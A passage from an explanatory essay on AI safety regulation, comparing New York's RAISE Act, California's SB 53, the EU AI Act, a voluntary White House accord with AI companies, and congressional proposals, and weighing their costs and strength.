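New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the two as they stood when California acted. It finds that New York's bill counted harm only if it was a probable consequence of what the developer did and the developer could not reasonably have prevented it otherwise. California's law has neither condition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version of the RAISE Act closer to California's law in December 2025.

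### Europe's adjustable threshold

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer may try to prove otherwise, so when experts disagree about a large model, the burden of proof falls on the developer. If a model is above the threshold, its developer must test it, reduce the risks found, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

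The European Commission can also include smaller models based on other criteria, such as test results or the number of business users. A scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert it to a model that the threshold missed. This partly answers Newsom's objection about small but dangerous models. The politicians who wrote the Act also did not have to predict which models would be dangerous in 2026, because they left that to specialists who could look at the models.

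The Act states the developers' duties in general terms, and a code of practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted the code over several months with comments from about a thousand participants, including the companies. Bengio chaired one of the working groups. The final text, published in July 2025, lists loss of control, the alarmed camp's main concern, as one of four risks that signers must always assess. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty.

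The duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but it did not propose changing the schedule for the most powerful models. Four months of enforcement is too short to show whether the Commission will use its powers against a company that disputes the science.

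### The White House accord

The Trump administration has relied on promises instead. On 29 September 2026 the president and six companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence", the White House's new name for AI. The vice-president used the launch to praise the policy of working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

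The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord, which Semafor called "nonbinding" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Each company has until 31 December to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. The board reviews also have a January date, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

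Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. The schedule is also awkward, because the companies must hire auditors a month before the standards for the controls being audited are settled.

The provisions that California dropped included outside audits. SB 1047 would have made them compulsory from January 2026, with a redacted report published and the full report available to the attorney general on request. The accord brings audits back but does not make them legally binding. This suggests that the companies objected to audits less than it seemed during the fight over SB 1047, or that they mind audits much less when nobody can punish them for a bad result. Auditors also have an obvious reason to be lenient when the company chooses and pays them.

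### Competing proposals in Congress

Federal lawmakers have proposed measures ranging from liability to a complete halt, and people would need to be much more alarmed about AI to support some than others. Someone who is hardly alarmed could support the bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, which would make companies liable when their agents hack someone. Supporting Ted Lieu's "kill switch" would take a little more alarm.

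Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went further in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit advanced systems to an Energy Department testing programme and forbid them to release a system without taking part. The requirement would be worthwhile if the tests are good and the danger is real, but it would mostly cause delay if the sceptics are right.

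The pause on advanced AI that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want makes sense only if the alarmed camp is roughly right. In the example above, even a pause that removed all the risk would be worth at most 0.5 units to the sceptic and 100 to the alarmed expert. If the pause also did 10 units of harm, the sceptic would not vote for it, however carefully it was drafted.

Congress has also argued about whether to let states pass such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Federal law can override SB 53, so a weak federal law with a broad ban on state rules could leave California with less protection than it has now. For that reason, the Senate Commerce Committee's negotiations with the industry matter to both camps. Any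 bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### Too weak for one camp, too costly for the other

If the alarmed camp is right, reporting rules are not enough. In the example, the alarmed expert's expected loss under the reporting rule is 90 units out of 100. SB 53 gives a developer up to 15 days to report a disaster it discovers, unless lives are in imminent danger. The developer writes its own safety plan and can change it as long as it publishes the reasons, so the duty to follow the plan does little to constrain a company whose plan is vague. A $1 million fine would be at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

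A weak rule may also take the place of a stronger one. Bommasani and colleagues describe how American tobacco companies lobbied for a single mild warning on cigarette packets, which became compulsory in 1966, and fought stronger ones. AI companies could likewise point to SB 53 whenever somebody proposes licensing. Supporters of the law can reply that the realistic alternative in 2025 was another veto from Newsom. They are probably right, but that doesn't show how much safety the law provides.

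The sceptics worry that regulation protects large firms from competition. A compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking this kind of advantage.

This criticism seems overstated for SB 53. Most of the law's duties start at $500 million in revenue, and the biggest developers had already published safety plans voluntarily. The objection is more serious for a licence, which could stop a small company from releasing anything until an official had approved it. It also applies to the accord, though the accord carries no penalties. Six large companies are now helping the White House define good internal controls, and a later Congress could make those standards binding on competitors that had no part in the discussion.

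Legislators could reduce both risks by exempting small developers and deciding in advance what evidence would make the rules stricter. The European law does some of this, since an alert from the scientific panel can lead the Commission to impose the full duties on another model without a new vote. California's law has nothing comparable. The state's technology department must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, but only the legislature can change them.
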